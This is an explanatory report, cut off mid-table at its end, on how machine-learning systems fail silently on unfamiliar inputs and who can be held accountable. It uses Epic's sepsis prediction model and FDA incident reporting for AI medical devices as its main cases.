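# Accountability and transparency for AI systems that fail silently on unfamiliar inputs

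## What it means for an AI system to fail silently, and who could answer for it

A machine-learning model is a program that learns rules from examples. Its developers collect past cases with known answers (the training data), adjust the model's internal numbers until its outputs match those answers, and test it on more cases of the same kind. Hospitals use such models to spot patients who are getting worse, and carmakers use them to find pedestrians in camera images. Once in use, a model returns an answer for nearly any input in the right format, including inputs unlike its training data. Researchers call these unfamiliar inputs "out-of-distribution."

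A silent failure is a wrong output that comes with no error, warning or drop in stated confidence. Other failures are easier to notice. A crash stops the program, an error message halts one task and gives a reason, and a low-confidence answer carries a score that people or software can act on. Many systems automatically accept a prediction when its confidence score reaches a set threshold and otherwise abstain, which means they refuse to answer or hand the case to a person. In such a system, a silent failure is a wrong prediction whose score reaches the threshold. Image classifiers in use commonly work this way (Shin and Kim, 2026, *A Canary in the Neural Mine*), so their confident errors pass to whatever depends on them.

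The problem is confident mistakes on unfamiliar inputs, where past test results give little guidance and the confidence score can mislead. Models also make confident mistakes on ordinary cases, and they get many unfamiliar inputs right.

### Why the confidence score does not fall

A logistic classifier might estimate the chance of a disease from one blood measurement, x, scaled so that a typical patient's value is 0. It would multiply x by a weight, 2 in this example, and convert the product into a probability.

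p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2x))

Every patient in the training data had a value between −3 and 3. The formula gives a risk of 0.5 at 0, about 0.88 at 1 and 0.9975 at 3, or odds of about 400 to 1. That last figure is based on real patients with values near 3. Suppose a new patient has a value of 10, perhaps because the laboratory's analyser is faulty or because the patient has a condition that nobody in the training data had. The formula gives a risk above 0.99999999, or odds of about 485 million to 1, even though the training data included no patients with values near 10 and the true risk there could be anything. The formula has no term for the distance between an input and the training data, so its predictions become more confident as values move further outside the range of that data.

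A confidence threshold makes the problem worse. If the hospital asks a doctor to review every case where the model's confidence is below 0.95, the doctor will review the patient at 1 but not the patient at 10.

Neural networks can behave in the same way. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this for ReLU networks, a common family whose units pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero, in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions and applies a linear formula in each. Scaling up almost any input eventually moves it into an outer region that it never leaves, where the score for each class changes at a constant rate. The gap between the top score and the others then grows without limit, so the probability assigned to the top class approaches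 1. The proof needs only a mild condition on the network, but it assumes that inputs can grow without limit, so it does not directly cover images, whose pixel values are bounded.

Image models have a related weakness. One that Shin and Kim examine represents each picture as 768 numbers, then reduces them to a single confidence score. Near any given picture, small changes along 767 of the 768 directions don't change the score, to a first approximation. A picture can therefore become unusual in many ways without changing the score.

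Hein and colleagues also showed that a different design, the radial basis function network, whose units respond only to inputs close to stored examples, drifts towards equal probabilities for all classes far from its data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding a specially built output class prevents confidence from becoming arbitrarily high on such inputs. Developers can also add detectors for unfamiliar inputs, though these make errors too. Overconfidence is thus partly a design choice, and the people who make that choice can be held accountable for it.

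### How the data can change

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a model and the data it receives in use. The clearest form is a new kind of input. The textbook chapter *Planning for Mistakes* gives the example of a driverless train whose model detects adults on the track but misses children and unicyclists, because the training data included none. Anyone who looked at the camera image would see the problem.

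The mix of familiar inputs can also change. Learning algorithms keep their overall error low by doing well on common cases at the expense of rare ones, so errors increase when rare cases become common. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the example of a medical imaging system trained on a university hospital's patients and then used at a hospital for veterans or rural patients. Each image may look ordinary, so only someone tracking how often each kind of case appears would notice the change.

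A model can also fail because the relation between input and outcome changes while the inputs stay the same. If a model predicts commuting times from the hour and the weather, its prediction for eight o'clock on a dry Tuesday will be wrong when a bridge closure doubles the drive. The inputs are familiar, so inspecting them won't reveal the fault, and someone has to compare the predictions with what happened.

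Engineers try to limit these failures by defining an operational design domain, the conditions in which a system should work. A driving system's domain might be freeways in daylight and good weather. Ideally, the system checks that it is inside its domain and refuses to run elsewhere, but the National Academies warn that if the check for fog relies on another learned model, that check will sometimes be wrong too. The system can also meet unfamiliar inputs inside its domain, such as a sofa lying on a freeway on a clear day.

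### What each party can see

Six parties recur in disputes over such failures, and each has a different view of the system.

| Party | Can usually see | Can usually change |
|---|---|---|
| Developer: builds the model or system and supplies it | Training data, test results, design choices; often little of the inputs in use | The model, its warnings, its stated limits |
| Deployer: puts the system to use, such as a hospital or an airline | Local inputs, complaints, some outcomes; seldom the training data | Whether, where and under what supervision the system runs |
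| Operator: works with the system or supervises it, such as a nurse or a driver | The case at hand and the system's output | The decision of the moment, if there is time |
| Affected person: a patient, passenger or passer-by | The harm, though often not the system's part in it | Very little beforehand; can complain or sue afterwards |
| Auditor: an outside examiner | Whatever the developer or deployer opens to inspection | Nothing directly; can report findings |
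| Regulator | What firms must file, and what an investigation turns up | Conditions of sale and use, recalls, penalties |

Judging whether an input is unfamiliar requires both the input and the training data, and hardly anyone in the table has both. A deployer could instead count errors once outcomes are known, but Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) observe in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that outcomes often arrive late or never. Teams therefore commonly track changes in the input data. Detecting a change does not show whether the model has got worse, and a fault in the pipeline that prepares the data can look much like a change in the patients or customers.

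Sometimes the model itself changes. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes how developers using OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023 found that it followed instructions differently and wrote code in a different style, with no announced update. Reports on developer forums revealed the change about a week after it began. Monitoring error rates does not catch this kind of change.

### Accountability and the barriers to it

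Writers often confuse responsibility with liability, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes, and they also confuse these with accountability and transparency. Accountability is a duty to explain and justify what a system did to someone who can impose consequences. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Moss and colleagues, 2022) takes this idea from the political scientist Mark Bovens, who describes a relation between an actor and a "forum", which might be a court, an agency, a journalist or the injured person. Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame or praise. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty, and strict liability does not require proof of fault. Transparency is access to information about the system and the people behind it.

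Liability, transparency and accountability do not always occur together. A manufacturer that settles a claim in secret has met a liability without explaining what happened. A developer that publishes every test result is transparent, but it is not accountable if nobody has the power to question it. *Trust Is Not Enough*, published in Communications of the ACM, argues that to ask for redress, injured people must first know that a system was in use and whom to contact. When a system fails silently, they have no reason to ask about either.

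In 1996 Helen Nissenbaum, a scholar of technology and ethics, described four barriers that keep people from answering for harm that computers cause. *Therac-25*, a case study from the University of Texas's Ethics Unwrapped, applies them to a 1980s radiation-therapy machine whose software faults injured and killed patients. Cooper, Nissenbaum and colleagues restated the barriers for machine learning.

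The problem of "many hands" is the difficulty of finding who is to blame for a harm when many people contributed to it. Machine learning adds contributors: one group frames the task, others gather the data or train the model, someone else monitors it in use, and the system may be built on another company's general-purpose model. If a model fails because a hospital's patients differ from the training data, the fault could lie with the people who chose the data, with a developer who never stated the model's limits, or with a hospital that ignored them. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing such harms as a solvable technical challenge.

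The industry presents "bugs" as inevitable errors. That may have been an obvious dodge in 1996, but the excuse is more plausible now because statistical error really is part of machine learning. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer detector with 94% accuracy in tests, whose developers could find an excuse whether or not that accuracy holds in use. If it drops, they can call the problem a bug rather than negligence or distribution shift. If it holds, they can turn to another barrier to accountability, blaming the computer, and say that the system performed as specified and the missed tumour fell within the expected 6%.

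Neither excuse fits an unfamiliar input well. The 94% figure is an average, and it applies only to patients like those in the test. *Planning for Mistakes* describes a train that detects obstacles with 99.99% accuracy but consistently misses wheelchair users. That average is useless for judging their safety, and people chose the test that failed to reveal the problem.

The remaining barrier is ownership without liability, where owners claim strong property rights in a system but use licence terms to disclaim responsibility for its results. Trade secrecy also keeps independent auditors out. Makers of robots and vehicles may also shift the blame to the human user. Cooper and colleagues favour strict liability when many people contribute to a harm, because it moves the cost from the victims to those best placed to prevent the harm.

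### Is there always someone to hold responsible?

All four barriers presuppose that somebody is answerable but hard to reach. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias made the more radical claim that for some machines, nobody is answerable. The argument starts from the premise that it is unjust to hold people responsible for what they could not control. An ordinary machine comes with an operating manual that sets out how it will behave, which transfers control, and therefore responsibility, from the manufacturer to the operator. If the machine departs from its specification, responsibility returns to the manufacturer.

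A learning machine upsets this arrangement. Its knowledge is stored in numerical weights that nobody can read, and it may keep changing in use, so the manufacturer cannot predict its behaviour and the operator has no reliable manual. Matthias imagines an adaptive lift that has learned the traffic of its building and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour. Another example is a lung-cancer detector used in remote areas because they have no senior pathologist, which means that none can check its diagnoses. Matthias concludes that society faces a responsibility gap because it will not give up such machines.

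Part of this argument fits silent failure poorly because it relies on machines that keep learning in operation, whereas many models stay fixed after release. Developers can test a fixed model and state the limits of that testing. Matthias allows, in a footnote, that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts whose manual does not warn of their dangers. The closest equivalent to such a manual for a learned model is a model card, a short structured document that describes the model's intended use, test results and limits.

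The main reply to the gap argument is that people chose to deploy the system and where to use it. Lauwaert and Oimann (2025), in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, deny that responsibility requires control at the moment of harm. For example, a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure and injures a cyclist has no control of the wheel at that moment, but is responsible because they knew of the risk, weighed it and chose to drive. Johnson (2014), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, argues that the gap argument treats two decisions as one, releasing a machine that nobody understands and accepting that nobody will answer for it. The technology does not force people to make the second decision.

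Responsibility then depends largely on knowledge. Lauwaert and Oimann grant that a gap may remain where nobody could have foreseen the consequences, though ignorance does not excuse those who had a duty to know. Hardly anyone can foresee a particular unfamiliar input, but anyone who releases a model for use in a hospital or on a street can foresee that some will occur. The reply therefore works well against developers and deployers, who can find out what the training data covered. It is weaker against operators, even though Lauwaert and Oimann treat the user, such as the occupant of a self-driving car, as the most obvious candidate for blame. A nurse who has never learned which patients a model was tested on lacks the warning that a diagnosis gives the driver with epilepsy.

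Lauwaert and Oimann also distinguish a true responsibility gap from the problem of many hands. When the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized in 1987, killing nearly 200 people, several people were at fault, and it was hard to work out how much responsibility each of them bore. Silent failures will often resemble this case because too little is known about who did what, a problem that better evidence can ease.

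Before judging a particular failure, an investigator therefore needs to establish who could have noticed it, given what each party could see at the time. The investigator also needs to establish who was injured, who bore any cost or penalty that followed, and what records existed from which an outsider could reconstruct what the system did and what its developer knew about its limits.

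## Sepsis alerts in American hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Prompt treatment saves lives, but doctors often cannot recognise sepsis while it is developing. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that adults are hospitalised for sepsis 1.7 million times a year in the United States, and that mortality rises 4% with each hour treatment is delayed.

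Many American hospitals therefore use software that monitors patients' records and alerts staff to possible sepsis. In 2021, 56% of American hospitals and health systems were using electronic health records from Epic Systems. The company had released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Dutta and colleagues think the model may be the most widely used machine-learning model in health care. Epic is the model's developer, the hospitals are its deployers, and the nurses and doctors who receive the alerts are its operators.

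The original version of Epic's sepsis prediction model is a logistic classifier that combines many measurements. Every 15 minutes it uses each patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100, and it triggers an alert if the score reaches the threshold the hospital has chosen. Epic built the model on data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Nearly every hospital that adopted it was therefore using it on patients from a different place and a later period.

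A patient who is developing sepsis but scores below the model's threshold triggers no alert, and looks the same on the screen as a patient in no danger.

### Epic's figures and Michigan's

Epic reported an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) of between 0.76 and 0.83 for the model. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means a perfect ranking.

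A hospital also needs to know how well the alert performs at the threshold it has chosen. Sensitivity is the share of sepsis cases that trigger an alert, and specificity is the share of patients without sepsis who trigger none. The positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct. AUROC does not depend on the threshold, so a nurse cannot use it to judge how likely an alert is to be correct.

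In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), University of Michigan researchers tested the model on data that its developer had not used. The data covered 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults at the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations (7%), and the model's AUROC was 0.63.

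At an alert threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, 18% of the total. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. It correctly flagged the other 843, so staff would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one case. Doctors could still recognise sepsis without an alert. Of the 843 patients the model caught, 660 received timely antibiotics anyway. That left 183 patients for whom an alert might have made a difference, or one for every 38 alerts.

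Part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures comes from what each side counted as sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which vary between hospitals. Epic had also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Antibiotics were also one of the model's inputs, so it could score well by flagging patients whom a doctor had already begun to treat. Dutta and colleagues describe a later analysis by Kamran and colleagues, in which the model's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47 when the researchers kept only the predictions made before treatment.

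Singh criticized Epic for using a definition that matters little to patients, not for miscalculating. A model can fall short in this way even on familiar patients, so the Michigan result is weak evidence of distribution shift. A study of nine hospitals in one network, where the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, is better evidence because a difference in definitions is unlikely to explain a spread within a single study. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses at once, perhaps because sepsis is harder to detect in people who are already very sick.

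Epic disputed the 2021 findings. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes a statement in which the company said that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning that a hospital should do first. Epic added that the model would probably have found 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. The point about thresholds is a fair response to the complaint about false alarms, but not to the AUROC of 0.63, which does not depend on the threshold. A higher threshold would also have missed more than 67% of cases.

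Epic also said that its customers have "complete transparency" into the model. It gave them a "model brief" with accuracy figures, but Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) note in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* that readers need institutional access to open it, so patients could not have read it. Federal rules did not require disclosure of such information to hospitals until later.

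### The first months of COVID-19

In the spring of 2020, hospitals were using the model on patients with COVID-19, a disease that did not exist when Epic collected its data. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts in four health systems, in Michigan, New York, Massachusetts and Missouri. They aligned the hospitals by the date of their first COVID-19 case, applied the same threshold of 6 at each, and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

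Three weeks before the first case, the hospitals together had 10,159 patients and generated 953 alerts a day. Three weeks after it, they had 6,634 patients, 35% fewer, and generated 1,363 alerts a day, 43% more. The share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Most large hospitals had an increase, while results at small ones varied.

In April 2020, between three and four weeks after the University of Michigan's hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient, its committee for clinical AI decided to switch off the sepsis alerts after nurses complained that there were too many. Singh, who chaired the committee, later co-wrote a letter about the episode in the New England Journal of Medicine. The letter, *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), calls the alerts spurious and attributes them to "dataset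 shift", its term for distribution shift. Before the pandemic, a fever in a hospital patient was a useful sign of bacterial sepsis, but it became less reliable once many patients had fevers from a virus.

That explanation is plausible but unproven. Wong, Singh and colleagues state that they did not measure the model's accuracy. They point out that hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. Cancellations alone could raise the share of patients with alerts but not the total number, so the extra alerts must have come from new patients or from higher scores among those already there. More than a quarter of COVID-19 patients in hospital during the first wave needed intensive care or died, so many of the alerts may have correctly identified people in danger. But an alert that prompts staff to treat a bacterial infection is of limited use for a patient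 with a viral one.

The complaints revealed only false alarms, because a nurse has nothing to report when a patient with sepsis triggers no alert. A nurse who answers a needless alert soon learns that it was a false alarm, and after several in one shift has good reason to report it. If the pandemic had lowered scores instead of raising them, the wards would have had fewer alerts and the committee might have heard nothing. Switching off the alerts also stopped any correct ones. Michigan later turned the model back on and used it until moving to a newer version in November 2024.

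Finlayson and colleagues drew on the episode to write a checklist of changes in technology, in the patients or setting, and in people's behaviour that can disrupt a clinical model. Most of their examples are much harder to notice than a pandemic. Their *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"* describes a model for predicting deaths in intensive care that deteriorated suddenly when the hospital changed its data software, because the new software recorded identical measurements slightly differently. Another model, for rheumatoid arthritis, had an AUROC of 0.91 at a university hospital and 0.74 at a public one. When Medicare introduced new billing codes for sepsis, recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately, which would mislead any model that learned from billing data.

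Under the checklist, a governance committee monitors accuracy and tracks changes in equipment and software, while frontline clinicians report predictions that clash with their own judgement. Clinician reporting works best for false alarms, because an alert prompts clinicians to check it against the patient's condition. They can spot a missing alert only if they already suspect sepsis and question why the model has not flagged it.

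### Version 2 and the choice of threshold

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses a large set of decision trees instead of a single formula, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients' data. According to Epic, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 by August 2025, while more than 100 still used the original.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues tested version 2 of Epic's sepsis model on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had tuned it to their own patients. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic had found in its own testing at three sites. The paper's source for Epic's figures is a Microsoft Teams meeting with two Epic employees. Version 2 was clearly better than the original, which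 scored 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients.

To compare the sites, the researchers found the score at which each hospital system would catch 60% of its sepsis cases.

| Health system | Sepsis incidence | AUROC | Threshold for 60% sensitivity | Specificity | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 0.83 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 0.88 | 26% |
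| Emory Healthcare, Georgia | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 0.94 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 0.96 | 20% |

The thresholds for catching 60% of sepsis cases range from 14 to 37, so a score of 30 means something different at Michigan than at Emory. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and the only visible effect would have been fewer alerts. Epic suggests starting at 25 when evaluating version 2, which is too high for Michigan to reach 60% and lower than the threshold at which Emory reaches it.

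The share of right alerts also depends on how common sepsis is.

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × incidence) / (sensitivity × incidence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − incidence))

Suppose 10,000 patients come to a hospital where the model has Michigan's sensitivity of 0.60 and specificity of 0.83. At an incidence of 4.1%, 410 of them develop sepsis and the model flags 246. It also flags 17% of the 9,590 patients without sepsis, which makes 1,630 false alarms, so about 13% of the alerts are right. At MetroHealth's incidence of 1.8%, the model flags 108 of 180 patients with sepsis and 1,669 of the others, so only about 6% of the alerts are right, even though the model's sensitivity and specificity are unchanged.

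MetroHealth's actual figure was 20%, because the model's specificity there was much higher. The calculation shows the risk a hospital takes if it relies, without checking, on sensitivity and specificity measured at another hospital where sepsis is more common.

These results leave out some sepsis cases. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if a blood count is not yet available, because those early scores are too erratic. The researchers therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases, and the model had no reliable score for any of them. The study also counted a case as sepsis only if a doctor had ordered cultures and antibiotics. If the model and the doctors both missed a patient's sepsis, the patient counted as healthy and the model's low score counted as correct, so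 this silent failure raised the model's measured accuracy.

A model's measured accuracy also depends on how researchers count alerts. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran version 2 without local tuning on 31,951 hospitalisations at three Boston-area hospitals. When they judged it by each patient's highest score, as most studies do, the AUROC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. When they instead checked, hour by hour, whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours, which is closer to what a nurse wants to know, the AUROC dropped to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. Judging by patient makes the model look better partly because people without sepsis tend to go home within hours and have little time to set off a false alarm. The tuned versions that Wong and colleagues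 tested did better in a similar analysis, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 over 12 hours, so local tuning may account for some of the difference.

Wong and colleagues recommend that hospitals silence repeat alerts, for instance for eight hours after each one, to reduce the burden on staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated this, the AUROC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance. Patients who go on to develop sepsis often set off a false alarm early in their stay, and the silent period that follows can include the hours when a real alert is due. Silencing repeat alerts therefore reduces the false alarms that nurses complain about but increases the number of missed alerts, which nobody sees.

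Patel and colleagues reviewed 22 external validations of Epic's prediction tools, covering over 2.3 million patients, and pooled the results for each tool that had more than one study. The original sepsis model had a pooled AUROC of 0.65, well below the range of 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic reported. Epic's tools for predicting hospital readmission and death within a year also fell short of the company's figures. Results varied so much between sites that the averages are not a reliable guide to performance at any particular hospital, and the sepsis figure comes from only three studies.

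Some findings about Epic's models are more favourable. Epic's Deterioration Index, which predicts transfers to intensive care and deaths, had a pooled AUROC of 0.79, close to the 0.80 that Epic reported. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, summarises a study by Nahass and colleagues that linked automatic alerts from this index to fewer deaths among inpatients. Those alerts went straight to a rapid response team, so the result reflects the team's work as well as the model's accuracy. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study that found a possible benefit from the sepsis model, in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after the alerts began. They consider the study highly prone to bias because it identified patients from billing codes.

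### Whose job it is to look

Hospitals could have found most of these problems themselves, but few looked for them. For *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025) interviewed 21 experts about what happens to medical AI after a hospital installs it. Nearly all knew that models get worse over time, and most could describe a failure they had seen. Someone had almost always discovered the failure by chance. None of the experts described a well-resourced, structured plan for maintenance, even at large academic hospitals. One chief medical informatics officer recalled that the hospital had monitored nothing about five years earlier, and had then settled on checking each model once a year.

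At a medical institution where one computer scientist worked in the IT department, the laboratory system produced wrong results for six months, and nobody noticed until a researcher remarked that the data made no sense. The system was ordinary software, not an AI model, but models such as Epic's take this kind of data as input. A sepsis model given those results would have kept producing scores every 15 minutes.

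The "responsibility vacuum" of the title is a situation in which many professions contribute to a system and none maintains it. One machine-learning researcher said that checking on a model in use was not a researcher's job. Others doubted that hospital IT departments could do it, since those departments already struggle to keep old software running. That leaves the doctors, who have neither the time nor the training. A legal expert compared the arrangement to a football team that sends everyone off the field except the goalkeeper. Here the problem of many hands arises before any harm occurs, so nobody collects the evidence an investigator would later need.

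Owens and colleagues also argue that hospitals have a reason not to measure their models' errors. Institutions sometimes escape liability for harms they say they never knew about, and measuring the errors would create evidence against the hospital. They call this "strategic ignorance", a term from the sociologist Linsey McGoey. It would help explain why hospitals neglect a problem that their own experts understand. However, the argument about liability rests mainly on earlier scholarship. The interviewees quoted on the subject talk about the fear of being left behind by competitors, which would lead hospitals to behave in much the same way.

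The study cannot show how common any of this is. The researchers chose interviewees for their expertise, partly through personal contacts and referrals from other interviewees. All of the interviewees did some academic research, only three worked mainly as clinicians, and all described events from memory. The interviews show how monitoring can be missed when no profession takes responsibility for it, but measuring how often this happens would require a survey of hospitals.

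One interviewee proposed that hospitals follow the example of medical laboratories. Federal rules require an American hospital laboratory to check even an approved test on its own premises and to appoint a director who answers for the results. A hospital with a similar director for AI would at least have one person responsible for knowing whether the sepsis model worked.

### What local checks can catch

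Local validation means testing a model on a hospital's own patients, ideally before anyone acts on its output. Dutta and colleagues did this at Mass General Brigham, a system of nine hospitals in the north-eastern United States. They trained version 2 on about 250,000 local encounters from 2023, then ran it from March to August 2024, storing the scores without showing them to clinicians.

The silent run covered 198,494 encounters. The AUROC was 0.90 in emergency departments but 0.76 in intensive care, where almost everyone is seriously ill. At the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms, 11% of alerts were correct, and no threshold brought that share above 50%. The results also depended on which official definition of sepsis the researchers used. Under the definition common in research, 5,832 encounters counted as sepsis. Only 2,366 did under the definition Medicare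 uses to judge hospitals, and the share of correct alerts fell from 11% to 7%.

Running the model silently also prevents its alerts from affecting which patients are counted as having sepsis. A live alert may lead a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and because those orders are part of the definition of a sepsis case, they can help make the alert count as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their figures, although the sepsis rate at their four sites did not change noticeably after version 2 was introduced.

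A silent trial measures performance only during the months it covers. Dutta and colleagues saw no decline in accuracy over their study period, but a trial at Michigan that ended in February 2020 would have given no warning of what happened in April. Silent trials also cannot identify patients whose sepsis nobody treated, unless doctors review the records of people with low scores. Failures in rare groups of patients are also easy to miss. One informaticist interviewed by Owens and colleagues imagined several nurses noticing, months apart, that a tool had failed the same uncommon kind of patient, and each assuming it was an isolated case.

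A governance committee can catch some problems that a trial misses. It can collect reports about the model, recheck it after a software change, and switch it off, as Michigan's committee did. But the committee depends on others to send it reports or outcome data, and monitoring before outcomes are known gives only indirect evidence of how well the model works.

Small hospitals have the most trouble tuning and testing the model. Epic recommends at least 35,000 encounters for tuning version 2 of its sepsis model. The two smallest hospitals in the Mass General Brigham study had 11,215 between them in five and a half months, so at that rate each would need about three years to collect enough. Only 102 of the 11,215 encounters involved sepsis, too few to show how the model performs on any uncommon group of patients. A legal expert whom Owens and colleagues interviewed expected a model that works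 at a large academic centre to fail at a community clinic in southern Idaho without anyone noticing.

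## Medical AI devices: what incident reports miss and audits can find

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises many AI products for sale as medical devices, including programs that look for disease in scans. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026) reports only three that researchers had evaluated for their effect on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. Evidence of how the rest affect patients must come mostly from everyday use.

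The FDA tracks medical devices after sale mainly through MAUDE, a public database of incident reports. MAUDE dates from a time when these devices were mostly hardware, such as stents and hip implants.

### Who must report, and why some errors produce no report

Manufacturers, importers and "user facilities" such as hospitals must report certain incidents, as Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) explain in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*. Doctors, nurses and patients may report voluntarily. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and any malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again. They usually have 30 days, or five if they must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health.

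An incident report names the device and its manufacturer, gives the dates of the event and the report, and classifies the event as a malfunction, an injury, a death or something else. According to *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, it can also include a short description of what happened and the manufacturer's account of its response.

Someone has to recognise an error before it can be reported. Suppose a program marks a scan as clear, the radiologist agrees and the patient goes home. If a doctor finds a tumour two years later, it may look like a new one. To connect it to the program, someone would have to find the old scan, re-examine it and know what the program's output was.

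One report in the database shows how such an error can surface. In January 2019 a patient had a negative result on a heart test called a HeartFlow analysis, and later developed serious chest pain. A CT scan then showed that the first result was wrong, and doctors urgently referred the patient for a heart procedure. Without the pain and the second scan, nobody would have known there was an error to report. HeartFlow eventually traced the error to a human analyst, not its software.

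Some failures can't be seen in any single case. If a device gives a patient an 80% chance of a disease and the patient turns out not to have it, the device may still be working properly, since one in five such patients should not have it. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that gives 80% to each of 100 patients, of whom only 30 have the disease. That device is clearly faulty, but only someone who looks at the whole group can tell. Incident reports also miss distribution shift, because a change in a hospital's patients is not an "adverse event" and the reporting system has no way to record it.

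### What 943 reports contain

Babic and colleagues linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to a set of 823 AI devices. They state that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. The reports are less concentrated in their own breakdown by product code, the FDA's label for a type of device. The two largest codes account for 594 reports (63%) and the four largest for 776 (82%).

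The two devices with the most reports are a laboratory machine that identifies microbes and DarioHealth's blood glucose monitor. They are not necessarily the worst devices, because their manufacturers may be more careful about reporting. Nobody records how often each device is used, so the reports can't be turned into error rates.

All 943 reports lack the location of the event. The date is missing from 32% and the reporter's occupation from 30%, compared with 22% and 13% of reports on medical devices in general. The missing locations matter most for unfamiliar inputs, because without them an investigator can't check whether errors cluster at one hospital or among one kind of patient.

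The categories are also unreliable. Only two reports describe deaths, both of people who used the glucose monitor, and neither family blamed the device. A remote heart-rate monitoring system has only two reports, but both describe emergency alerts that failed to reach the right people.

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined devices cleared up to July 2023 and found adverse-event reports for only 5.2% of them, a lower rate than for comparable devices without AI. The AI devices may be safer, or their errors may be harder to notice. A separate set of 266 reports, cited in *From model failure to system harm*, offers slightly more evidence that errors go unnoticed, since 16% describe actual harm and only 4% describe near misses. A near miss gets reported only if someone catches the error in time, so near misses would make up a small share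 of reports if staff seldom noticed errors. The share would also be small if staff didn't bother to report errors that hurt nobody.

### The FDA's move towards monitoring

Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers update the FDA each quarter if they have significantly changed the training data or if the conditions of use have changed. They concede that a manufacturer won't always know when patients change. *From Bench to Bedside* quotes the FDA's 2025 draft guidance as saying that manufacturers "should have a postmarket performance monitoring plan".

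The agency's latest step is a contract with ECRI, a health care safety nonprofit. In November 2026, ECRI's president, Marcus Schabacker, said the nonprofit would help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in real use and was looking for hospitals to take part, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). ECRI has also expanded its own network for reporting device problems to cover AI.

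ECRI (2026) formally announced the contract on December 3. Yesil (2026) reports in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* that the project will analyse 12 months of data from participating hospitals and publish the results on public dashboards. Recruitment runs until March 2027, so the results will not be available soon. Hospitals that volunteer may already monitor their devices more closely than others do.

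### Audits that do not wait for a complaint

Auditors have several ways to look for errors that nobody has noticed.

| Method | Access needed | Who could do it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
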